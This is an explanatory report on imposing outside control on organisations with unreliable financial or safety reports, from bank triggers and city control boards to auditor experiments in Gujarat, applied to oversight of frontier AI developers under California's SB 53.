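# Outside control of AI developers whose financial or safety reports are unreliable

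## What is outside control, and when is it imposed?

Outside control means that a person or body from outside an organisation holds power over some of its decisions. Governments, courts and creditors have imposed it on cities that could not pay their debts, on banks close to failure and on companies that deceived their customers. By then, often nobody believes the organisation's own figures. American cities have been placed under fiscal boards since the late nineteenth century, according to the Center for Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in Puerto Rico. Deborah Kobes, who wrote a thesis on such boards, told its reporters that at least 120 cities and counties came under one between 1975, when New York City got its board, and 2009.

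Strictly, an outside control body is a board, monitor or official from outside the organization that can do more than inspect and report. Someone who may only read the books and publish an opinion does not qualify, though control is hardly possible without such a person. Outside control has become an issue for AI because the public learns most of what it knows about AI companies' safety from the companies themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey of the three laws, identifies their common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These requirements are met with documents that the companies write.

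### Why outsiders rely on self-reports

A self-report is an organisation's own account of its finances, safety tests, incidents or compliance. Outsiders rely on self-reports partly because an organisation's managers can open any file and question any employee, while outsiders see only what the managers release. AI companies admit this gap. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, introduces *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* by saying that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI labs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a record of how well Anthropic's raw models predict text, and noted that labs rarely share such data.

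The other reason is that checking takes expert time and repeats work that somebody has already done. Even financial auditors, who have had a century of practice, therefore take a good deal on trust. Under *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of American listed companies, an auditor seeks reasonable assurance, not certainty. Auditors rarely authenticate the documents they receive, and the standard does not require them to be experts in doing so.

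California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, reflects the same bargain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim. Verification here means checking a self-report against evidence that the reporting organisation did not select. The last condition matters most, because if a company chooses which files an outsider checks, the outsider's opinion covers only those files.

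### Four ways a report can be unreliable

The simplest case is honest error, such as a mistyped figure or an estimate that turns out to be wrong. ICPAK's *Auditors Responsibility to Consider Fraud*, an accountants' manual, lists both as examples. The remedy is to redo the calculation, publish a correction and fix the process that let the mistake through. Punishment tends to backfire, because people who expect a fine for every mistake will look less hard for them. California's legislators took some account of this. A State Assembly analysis of SB 53 records that they narrowed the ban on false or misleading statements to exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is harder to explain by concern for honest error.

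An omission leaves every figure in the report correct, but something the reader needed is unintentionally missing because nobody measured it or the form had no line for it. Checking the report item by item will never reveal an item that isn't there. An outsider has to start from the underlying records and check whether each important matter reached the report. The lasting remedy is a rule that lists what a report must contain.

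In selective disclosure, a company deliberately leaves out bad results. It might run ten tests and report accurately on only the seven it passed. Requiring reports to cover more items helps only a little, because the company still chooses which tests to report. The outsider needs the full set of results, or a list of the tests that the company wrote before running them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers of public information about AI systems usually cannot tell the exact conditions under which a developer ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings.

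A falsehood is a statement that its maker knows to be untrue. The PCAOB distinguishes fraud from error by intent, which matters to auditors because procedures that catch mistakes may miss lies. A liar can forge an approval or arrange for several employees to give the same misleading explanation. Managers are the best placed to deceive, since they can override the controls that would stop a subordinate. Auditors who suspect fraud therefore count stock without warning and question customers and suppliers. If the managers themselves are lying, better checking may not be enough, and somebody has to consider removing them.

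These faults overlap in practice. Under the auditing standard, an omission designed to deceive counts as fraud, so some selective disclosure is also fraud. A missing contract may be evidence of a crime or of bad filing. An outsider seldom knows at the start which fault is present, which is a good argument for starting with limited powers that can be expanded.

### Five degrees of power

Take an invented ferry company, Tarn Line, with twelve boats. It reports that every hull passed its yearly inspection and that it has money set aside for repairs. Then a boat takes on water, and an engineer finds cracks much older than the last clean certificate. An outsider might receive any of these powers over the company, each more intrusive than the one before:

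1. **To see.** The outsider may enter the yard, read the maintenance logs and accounts, and question the engineers.
2. **To verify.** The outsider picks three boats without notice, sends a surveyor of its own under the hulls, and asks the bank directly how much money is in the repair fund.
3. **To approve.** Tarn Line must get a signature before it adopts a budget, buys a boat or returns a repaired one to service. The company still makes the proposals.
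4. **To cap.** Tarn Line may carry no more than 3,000 passengers a day until every hull is sound, however good the case for a new route.
5. **To replace.** The outsider may dismiss the managing director and the board, or run the ferries itself.

Approval and caps look similar, but approval is decided case by case, so it needs staff who understand each case, and a company can wear them down with paperwork. A cap needs one number and a reliable way to measure it. Because a cap holds back the sound parts of the business along with the faulty ones, managers who want to grow must first fix problems they would rather ignore.

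The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones. An official who can refuse a budget but cannot verify its figures has to rely on what the company reported. The weaker powers do not depend on the stronger ones, since an outsider can verify figures without being able to change anything.

### Who holds which power

Auditors verify a company's reports and can refuse to endorse them, which may frighten lenders, but they cannot stop a purchase or dismiss anybody. Audits vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, ranked largely by how much the auditor must rely on the company's own claims. At the top level, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues judge the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They recommend that the industry start with the lowest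 level, which matches the best current practice.

An auditor without legal backing can examine a developer only if the developer invites it. In September 2026, California passed laws that register and credential AI auditors, but the laws do not require any developer to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An invited outsider may also have to accept the developer's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

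Regulators range across the whole scale, so you can't tell how strong a body is just from its being called a regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports under SB 53, mostly has the power to see. American banking agencies can use all five powers. Corporate monitors, whom companies accept under a court order or settlement, mainly see and verify, and a court or prosecutor can act on what they find.

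Control boards are bodies created by law, typically to approve or reject a government's budget, borrowing and major contracts. Their powers vary widely, and Kobes told the Center for Investigative Journalism that there is no real definition of a board. John Hill, who had worked on two of them, said that the Detroit commission left the mayor to run the city, whereas in Washington, DC, the nine largest departments reported to the board, which could also strike down legislation and submit its own budget. The Washington board had largely replaced those in charge, although the mayor kept the title. A receiver is one person who openly takes control of an organisation, sometimes under a milder title such as coordinator or emergency manager.

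### Triggers and exit conditions

A trigger is the event or finding that starts outside control, and an exit condition is the test the organisation must pass for control to end. A control board's control period is the time during which its approval powers are in force. American banking law has an unusually exact set of triggers, called "prompt corrective action", which Congress passed in 1991. The text is on the federal site govinfo. The triggers are based on a bank's capital, which is roughly its assets minus its debts.

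A bank that drops below the required minimum on any capital measure becomes "undercapitalized". Its regulator must watch it closely, and the bank must submit a recovery plan, generally within 45 days. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank's total assets may not grow from one quarter to the next, and it generally may not buy a company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. If its capital falls significantly below the minimum, or it fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, the regulator must impose at least one harsher measure from a set list. It can order the bank to shrink, hold a new election of directors, or dismiss executives who had been in office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized. If capital falls to the critical level, which regulators may not set below tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets, the regulator must generally appoint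 a receiver or similar official within 90 days. To take another course, the regulator must document why it would work better and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures the deposits.

Fixed triggers are useful because they limit regulators' room to give a troubled bank more time, which they are tempted to do. But the capital ratio is calculated from the bank's own accounts, so a bank with false accounts can stay above every threshold while it fails. The law partly addresses this by allowing regulators, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, to treat a bank they find in an unsafe condition more severely than its capital alone would warrant. A trigger for an organisation with unreliable reports probably needs a similar second route, based on somebody's judgement or on outside evidence.

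Exit conditions face the same difficulty. A parent company that controls an undercapitalized bank must guarantee the recovery plan until the bank has had adequate capital, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. For Detroit, the condition was a third balanced budget. Philadelphia's board, which dates from 1991, was still active in 2017, although legislators think of such boards as temporary. A balanced budget is a fair test for a city that overspent, but it would be a poor one for Tarn Line, because the company's certificates could not be believed. A better condition there would be a series of surprise surveys that matched the company's reports.

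### Budgets and commitments

An outside body can control an organisation's budget, its commitments, or both. A budget controller decides how much the organisation may spend and on what. A commitment controller decides whether the organisation is keeping its promises and who may release it from them. Suppose Tarn Line has promised to withdraw any boat with a crack longer than ten centimetres. A budget controller could refuse money for a new terminal and direct it to hull repairs. A commitment controller would check that the cracked boats were in dock and would decide whether to grant a request from the company to raise the limit to twenty centimetres.

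Budget control does not imply commitment control, or the reverse. A company can balance its books and break every safety promise it has made. Budget control is easier to enforce because an outsider can check whether a payment was made, whereas people can argue for months over whether a promise covers a particular case. But it also gives the outsider choices that affect everything the organisation does. *Financial Oversight Boards in the U.S. Federal System* (López-Santana, 2023) found that Puerto Rico's board had extensive powers over the budget while remaining largely unaccountable to elected officials. Commitment control is narrower and in one respect easier to defend, because the organisation made the promise itself.

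Outside control therefore depends on who has the power to release the company from a limit. If Tarn Line can move the limit to twenty centimetres on its own, the controller can enforce the old limit only until the company chooses to change it. The banking statute on govinfo prevents this at the weakest banks, which may not amend their charter or bylaws, or materially change their accounting methods, without prior written approval.

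### AI developers and the reports outsiders depend on

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for when it will delay or stop. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

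Outsiders in California depend on four main documents:

- the framework itself;
- a transparency report with each new frontier model, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played;
- a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models that a large developer uses internally, which goes to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence;
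- a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days of its discovery, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The developer writes all four. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full version for five years. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, adds that the state's current law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

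The framework comes closest to an enforceable commitment, since a large developer must comply with what it has published. But the developer can make a material change to its framework whenever it likes, without any outside body's agreement, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the ferry example, Tarn Line may choose twenty centimetres as long as it publicly explains the choice within a month.

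Whether the law covers a model depends on how many operations were used to train it, a number that developers usually keep secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), along with Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25. A lower threshold would cover more models, but outsiders would still have to rely on the developer's count. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

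## When does outside checking make an organisation's reports truthful?

### When a false report pays

An organisation has a financial reason to misreport when it would gain more from a false report than it should expect to lose in penalties. In symbols, misreporting pays when

G > p × d × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance that somebody checks the report, d is the chance that a check detects the falsehood, and F is the penalty. The right-hand side is the average penalty per false report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, trace this approach to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a government need not catch every offender as long as it raises the penalty for those it does catch.

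Suppose an honest inspection report would put one of Tarn Line's ferries in dock and cost the company $2 million in lost fares. The regulator checks a quarter of all reports, its surveyors find four out of five of the cracks they look for, and the fine is $5 million. The average penalty comes to only $1 million, so the company does better by lying. The regulator could try several remedies:

| Case | p | d | F | p × d × F | Does the $2 million lie pay? |
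|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 0.8 | $5m | $1m | Yes |
| Surveyors who miss nothing | 0.25 | 1 | $5m | $1.25m | Yes |
| Three times as many checks | 0.75 | 0.8 | $5m | $3m | No |
| Three times the fine | 0.25 | 0.8 | $15m | $3m | No |
| Fine capped at $1m, every report checked, every crack found | 1 | 1 | $1m | $1m | Yes |

In the last case, Tarn Line lies even though it knows the regulator will catch it, because the fine is half the cost of the repair. More inspection cannot deter a lie when the penalty is smaller than the gain. The maximum fine of $1 million in California's SB 53 can therefore deter only lies worth less than that, unless a developer also fears other consequences.

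Outside checking often makes a company's reports truthful, because a company exposed for false reporting can lose, for example, its customers, its licence or its directors' liberty. Kaplow and Shavell suggest treating the offender's wealth as the upper limit on this loss. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so its reports are least reliable when its creditors most need them.

The inequality also treats an organisation as one person weighing gains against risks. A manager may collect a bonus for a false report while the shareholders pay the fine two years later, and then the manager's own gain and risk matter more than the company's. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) covers this problem among many extensions of the basic theory, along with corruption and offenders who misjudge their chance of getting caught.

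Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence too. If Tarn Line's regulator also condemns one sound hull in ten, an honest company pays an average of $125,000 in fines (0.25 × 0.1 × $5 million). Honesty then saves the company $875,000 in expected fines instead of $1 million. Kaplow and Shavell derive the general rule that the chance of a false alarm must be subtracted from the chance of detection before multiplying by the fine, so an inspector who finds fault everywhere gives companies little reason to be honest.

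### Which reports to check

Audits are expensive, so an outsider has to decide when to use them. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party learns the outcome and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. Suppose a borrower will earn either $100 or $40. Without audits, the borrower will report whichever figure lets it repay less, so the repayment has to be the same in both cases. The lender can accept less in a bad year only if a claim of a bad year leads to an audit. Townsend proved, under some further assumptions, that the best contract of this kind has a fixed payment without an audit when the outcome is good, and an audit only when it is poor. Ordinary debt works in much this way, with bankruptcy as the audit. Auditing a random share of the claims of a bad year can work better still.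 Suppose the borrower owes $50 in a good year and $20 in a bad one, and loses everything if an audit exposes a lie. In a good year, it keeps $50 if it is honest, and either $80 or nothing if it lies. If it cares only about its average earnings, auditing three in eight claims of a bad year removes the advantage of lying, and the lender saves the cost of auditing the other five.

Kaplow and Shavell proposed charging an offender who confesses what it would expect to pay, on average, if it kept quiet, or slightly less. For Tarn Line that is $1 million, since hiding a crack means a one-in-five chance of a $5 million fine. The company then has no reason to hide cracks, and they cost it as much as before, so deterrence stays the same. The regulator saves the cost of examining everybody who confesses. If it demanded the full $5 million from those who came forward, none would. Kaplow and Shavell thought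 that real discounts for confession were often too small, and that some people also stay silent because they don't know they have broken a rule or have good grounds for thinking that nobody will find out. A discount also cannot make up for weak enforcement. If hiding costs $10,000 on average, the regulator can charge no more than $10,000 for a confession.

In both models, the checks go to reports that would reduce the reporter's payment or penalty if believed. Townsend's lender audits the borrower who claims to be unable to pay. In the fuller version of Kaplow and Shavell's model, which has many kinds of offence, the authority most often examines people who report that they did nothing wrong. A safety regulator following this approach would check the reports that claim there are no problems. Many regulators instead inspect companies that have just admitted a problem, which discourages companies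 from admitting problems.

Neither model covers the person doing the checking in much detail. Townsend noted that his model had no independent auditors, and he assumed that an audit always reveals the truth. Kaplow and Shavell allowed for honest mistakes by the examiner. But an auditor who depends on a company for business also has something to gain from a false report, so the same inequality applies to the auditor. Whether the auditor reports truthfully depends partly on how likely it is that anybody will check the audit and what happens to the auditor if they do.

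### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired, paid and supervised. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the scheme, each plant in the study chose and paid a certified private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

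The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But hardly anybody checked their work, so the chance of being penalised (p) was close to zero even though the penalty (F) was large. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

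The study covered all 473 plants that were subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers used a random draw to decide which plants would get the new system, and ended up with 233 plants under it and 240 under the old rules. For the 233 plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
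- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, which covered an average audit and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditor's readings. The colleges never audited plants of this type themselves. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
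- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This let the researchers see how inaccurate ordinary audits were. For particulate matter, the fine solid and liquid particles in chimney gas, auditors working under the old rules reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, and that 73 percent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. The auditors seem to have been inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all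 pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. But auditors working under it still put 39 percent of plants in the suspicious band for particulate matter, while the colleges put 14 percent there.

On the whole, there is strong evidence that auditors lied because of their circumstances rather than their character. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (15 out of 34 in the second year), so the researchers could test whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors by comparing each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. A stricter comparison, using the gap between each audit reading and its back-check, pointed the same way but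 was too noisy to be conclusive.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. To compare pollutants, they expressed each reading in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings of that pollutant vary. Among plants outside a separate experiment on inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

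The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They probably did so because the regulator treated them much more harshly. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. Truthful audits therefore changed the behaviour of plants that risked a serious penalty but had little effect on the rest.

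The experiment cannot show which of the changes caused the improvement. Every plant in the new system had an assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks from the start, and the sample was too small to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose them, even with back-checks, and higher pay without checks lets them take the extra money without auditing more honestly.

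The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from that of the rest of the new system, because the bonus began a year later. When it began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but not under the old rules, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the timing was not random, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. Under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately after a college had recently back-checked one of their plants, which tentatively suggests that back-checks mattered by themselves.

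The scheme did nothing about plants that refused to report, and roughly 30 percent filed no audit each year, with or without the new system. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but described these figures as far from definitive.

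### Inspecting the auditors of listed companies

American financial auditing provides a rough test of changing how auditors are checked while companies still hire and pay them. Until the early 2000s, auditors' work was subject only to peer review, in which one audit firm examined another, usually every three years, and the profession paid for it. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors instead. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits and the firm's system of quality control, and the board can penalise auditors. It publishes criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm doesn't fix them within 12 months.

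Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether the PCAOB's inspections of auditors made investors trust companies' reported profits more. When a company announces higher profits than analysts forecast, its share price tends to rise, and it should rise more if investors trust the figures. The researchers measured how strongly prices responded, over the three days around an announcement, to an earnings surprise of a given size. They measured this response before and after the first inspections for about 4,300 companies with large American auditors, and compared it with the response for about 580 foreign companies that traded on American exchanges but whose foreign auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected.

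Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1 percent moved an American company's share price by about 3.7 percent. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4 percent, an increase of nearly a fifth after adjusting for changes among the foreign companies. The increase was clearest after the full inspections that began in 2004. The more limited inspections of 2003 had a weaker effect, or no detectable effect, depending on the date the researchers used. We would expect this pattern if investors were responding to the inspections rather than to the general clean-up after the scandals.

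The small auditors allow a cleaner comparison, because the PCAOB took three years to inspect them all. Gipper and colleagues could compare American companies whose auditors had already been inspected with similar companies whose auditors were still waiting. The response to earnings news rose by about 28 percent, but the sample was small, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between individual companies.

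The main difficulty is that Sarbanes-Oxley introduced other reforms along with the inspections. It also required executives to certify their companies' accounts and larger companies to have an auditor assess their internal controls. Gipper and colleagues found that the effect was at least as large among smaller companies that were exempt from the audit of internal controls, so that rule is unlikely to explain it. They could not exclude a joint effect of the inspections and the other reforms. They also could not say whether a better system of peer review would have done as well, or whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, but the board did not fund the study.

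Share prices also show only that investors believed the accounts more, and investors can be wrong. Engineering colleges back-checked the reports in Gujarat, but nobody recounted the companies' inventory here. The study is decent evidence that inspecting auditors makes reports more credible, but only indirect evidence that it makes them more accurate.

### Two checkers that failed

Greece misreported its public finances even though an outside body checked them. Governments in the euro area must send their deficit figures to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In April 2009, Eurostat accepted a Greek deficit of 5 percent of national income for 2008. That October, a newly elected government revised the figure to 7.7 percent and raised the expected deficit for 2009 from 3.7 percent to 12.5 percent. Later revisions raised the 2009 figure above 15 percent. In January 2010, the European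 Commission blamed the unreliable figures on poor statistical methods, political interference and deliberate misreporting.

Eurostat had publicly doubted Greek figures before, but it mostly had to work with what the national authorities sent and had no general right to inspect the accounts behind the figures. Member states had resisted giving it stronger powers when the Commission asked for them in 2005. Misreporting was therefore hard to detect partly because the governments that Eurostat was supposed to check had chosen to limit its powers.

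The debt crisis changed EU governments' minds, and in 2010 they allowed Eurostat to examine the accounts of public bodies at every level of government when it saw a serious problem with a country's figures. A 2011 regulation introduced fines of up to 0.2 percent of national income for euro-area governments that misrepresent their deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. Spain received the first fine in 2015, for misreported health spending in the region of Valencia. It was about €19 million, far below the maximum.

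The right to see the accounts was probably the more useful reform. A fine on a government falls on taxpayers, and the ministers who approved the false figures may have left office before anyone discovers them. In Greece, the new government disclosed the larger deficit. A heavy automatic fine would have given it a reason to keep quiet, which is the mistake Kaplow and Shavell warn against.

Greece also shows that a truthful checker may need protection. Andreas Georgiou took over the country's statistics agency in 2010 and produced the higher deficit figure for 2009, which Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors then pursued him for years over it. He suffered more for his accurate report than most of the people responsible for the earlier false one.

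Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work. It used the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

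A researcher's personality quiz collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and the researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. PricewaterhouseCoopers nevertheless concluded in its assessment for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively. Most of the public first heard about the affair from newspapers in March 2018.

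The assessor may have done everything the order required. In this kind of assessment, the assessor checks whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, and can rely heavily on what managers assert. That is very different from tracing where users' data went. The FTC seems to have recognised this weakness. When it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also obtained a new order requiring the assessor to gather and test its own evidence rather than rely primarily on statements by management. The FTC can also remove the assessor.

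Even a $5 billion penalty would have been a poor deterrent in 2015 if Facebook's managers believed the assessor would never find anything. Facebook received that penalty only because journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee detected the violations.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the checker

Who chooses the checker matters because an organisation with a free choice can look for a lenient one and replace a strict one. The FTC's approval of Facebook's assessor did not solve this problem. An agency can reject a candidate who lacks experience, but it can hardly tell in advance which of several respectable firms will be the most lenient. Random assignment removes the problem, but a newly assigned auditor may need months to understand a complicated business. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year. AI developers, which mostly choose their own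 evaluators, could raise this objection with some justification, but it supports longer assignments rather than letting the developer choose.

The money for outside checking can come from the industry, but the organisation being checked must not be able to vary the payment according to the result. The PCAOB gets most of its funding from the listed companies whose auditors it inspects, and no single company can reduce its contribution because it dislikes an inspection. The fee must also cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, anyone who compared the price of an audit with the cost of the laboratory tests could have guessed that something was wrong long before the first back-check.

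Somebody also has to check the auditor's work, which the failed arrangements most clearly lacked. The Gujarat colleges that did this could not win plants of this type as clients, arrived unannounced, and measured the same thing as the auditor. The last condition is hard to meet in many fields. Somebody can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but there is no comparable way to check an assessor's judgement that a privacy programme is adequate. An outside body that wants honest checkers should therefore ask them for findings that somebody else could reproduce.

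Back-checkers may themselves need checking, and in principle so may every layer of checkers above them. In practice, each layer needs to test only a sample of the layer below, and its members have less to gain from any particular result than the people they check.

The evidence does not settle which of these things a government should change if it could change only one. The American results suggest that inspecting auditors helps even when companies still choose and pay them, whereas Duflo and colleagues expected back-checks alone to be weak. Still, a practical reason to start with back-checks is that they show how many reports are false. Before the colleges visited the plants under the old rules, people in Gujarat knew that the audits were bad, but nobody could have said that 29 percent of the readings were falsely compliant, or which auditors were responsible.

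## How do control boards take over a public budget, and with what results?

In March 1975, New York City's leading bankers told Mayor Abe Beame that they would no longer buy the city's debt. By September, the city was nearly out of cash, so New York State put the city's budget under a control board. The board held approval powers for 11 years and still meets at least once a year.

### How New York hid its deficits

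The law required New York City to balance its operating budget, which pays for day-to-day costs such as wages. *Taking Control* (McMahon, 2020) says the city began evading this rule in 1965, when Mayor Robert Wagner balanced a budget with bonds meant for capital projects. The economy was booming, so the city could not cite hardship as an excuse.

Suppose the city was about to spend $100 million more than it would collect. It could balance the budget on paper by recording $100 million in expected state aid. To pay wages, it then sold $100 million of revenue anticipation notes, which are short-term debts that a city promises to repay from income it expects soon. When the aid did not arrive, the city sold new notes to repay the old ones and recorded more doubtful income to cover the next year's gap. The debt grew each year by the amount of the deficit, which never appeared in the budget.

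The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, spent 19 months investigating how the city had sold its debt. According to the SEC (1977) staff report, short-term debt rose from $747 million in 1969 to $4.5 billion in June 1975. Much of the income backing this debt did not exist. The state comptroller found that the city had overstated its uncollected property tax, listed at $502 million, by about $408 million. The city had also levied taxes on property it owned. Of the $373 million in expected state and federal aid that the comptroller examined, $325 million was overstated.

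The city also understated its costs. It generally recorded spending only when it paid, so its accounts left out unpaid bills. It based pension costs on outdated assumptions and paid them two years late. The corrected deficit at the end of June 1975 was estimated at more than $5 billion. The city's records were too poor to support an exact figure.

Some of this was carelessness. Harrison Goldin, the city comptroller, later explained that departments negotiated their own grants and spent the money long before it came, if it ever came. The city also budgeted as if it would collect all of its property tax, although it always collected less than 95 percent. But the SEC's staff concluded that officials knew about the growing gap between income and spending, and that Beame and Goldin had misled investors when the city sold billions of dollars of debt. In October 1974, a consultant to Goldin wrote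 in an internal memorandum that the city was carrying forward bogus income, possibly more than $500 million.

The city had a great deal to gain from misreporting, because an honest report would probably have ended its borrowing. In April 1975, the law firm White & Case warned the banks selling the city's notes that the facts they would have to disclose would very likely make the notes unsaleable. The SEC's staff found that the banks, their lawyers and the credit rating agencies had all failed investors to varying degrees. As its financial position worsened, the city cut the minimum note purchase from $25,000 to $10,000 to attract individuals. Of the individual investors who answered an SEC questionnaire, 78 percent had believed the city's bookkeeping was good or excellent.

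The SEC published these findings two years after control began. They helped explain the crisis, and the SEC's final report (1979) treated bringing the facts to light as a major purpose of the investigation. The bankers had triggered the takeover by refusing to lend, but they refused late, after the city had sold about $4 billion of short-term debt in six months.

### Who sat on the board

The state first tried a weaker measure in June 1975, when it created the Municipal Assistance Corporation to borrow on the city's behalf, with a sales tax as security. The corporation could tell the mayor that a budget was unbalanced and discuss how to correct it, but these limited powers did not reassure lenders, and by late summer it was struggling to sell its own bonds. In September, Governor Hugh Carey persuaded the legislature to pass the Financial Emergency Act, which created the Emergency Financial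 Control Board (renamed the Financial Control Board in 1978).

The governor chaired the board. Its six other voting members were the state comptroller, Mayor Beame, City Comptroller Goldin and three people chosen by the governor. The first three appointees ran a telephone company, an airline and a manufacturer. Beame and Goldin could argue the city's case but could not veto decisions, because they had only two votes and the governor and the governor's appointees had four. The arrangement also made an elected politician, whom voters could remove, responsible for the board's decisions. McMahon, who favours reviving the board's powers, considers this important.

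### How control worked

Justia's *New York State Financial Emergency Act for the City of New York* (2025) includes many amendments made since 1975, but it shows how the system worked. During a control period, the board could revise any revenue estimate it found unreasonable, and it certified the figure the city had to use. The city could no longer balance its budget as it had before, by predicting more income to cover its spending.

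At least 50 days before each financial year, the city had to submit a four-year plan, which made it harder to balance one year by pushing costs into the next. The mayor had to certify that the assumptions were reasonable, and the board then had 45 days to decide. It had to approve any complete plan that met the legal standards, which included a balanced operating budget, full payment of debts and a reserve of at least $100 million. If it rejected the plan, it could order the city to cut total spending. If no plan was approved by the start of the year, the board wrote one itself.

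The board also re-examined the figures at least every quarter. When the city was spending too fast, it had to submit a correction, and the board could impose its own if the city did not.

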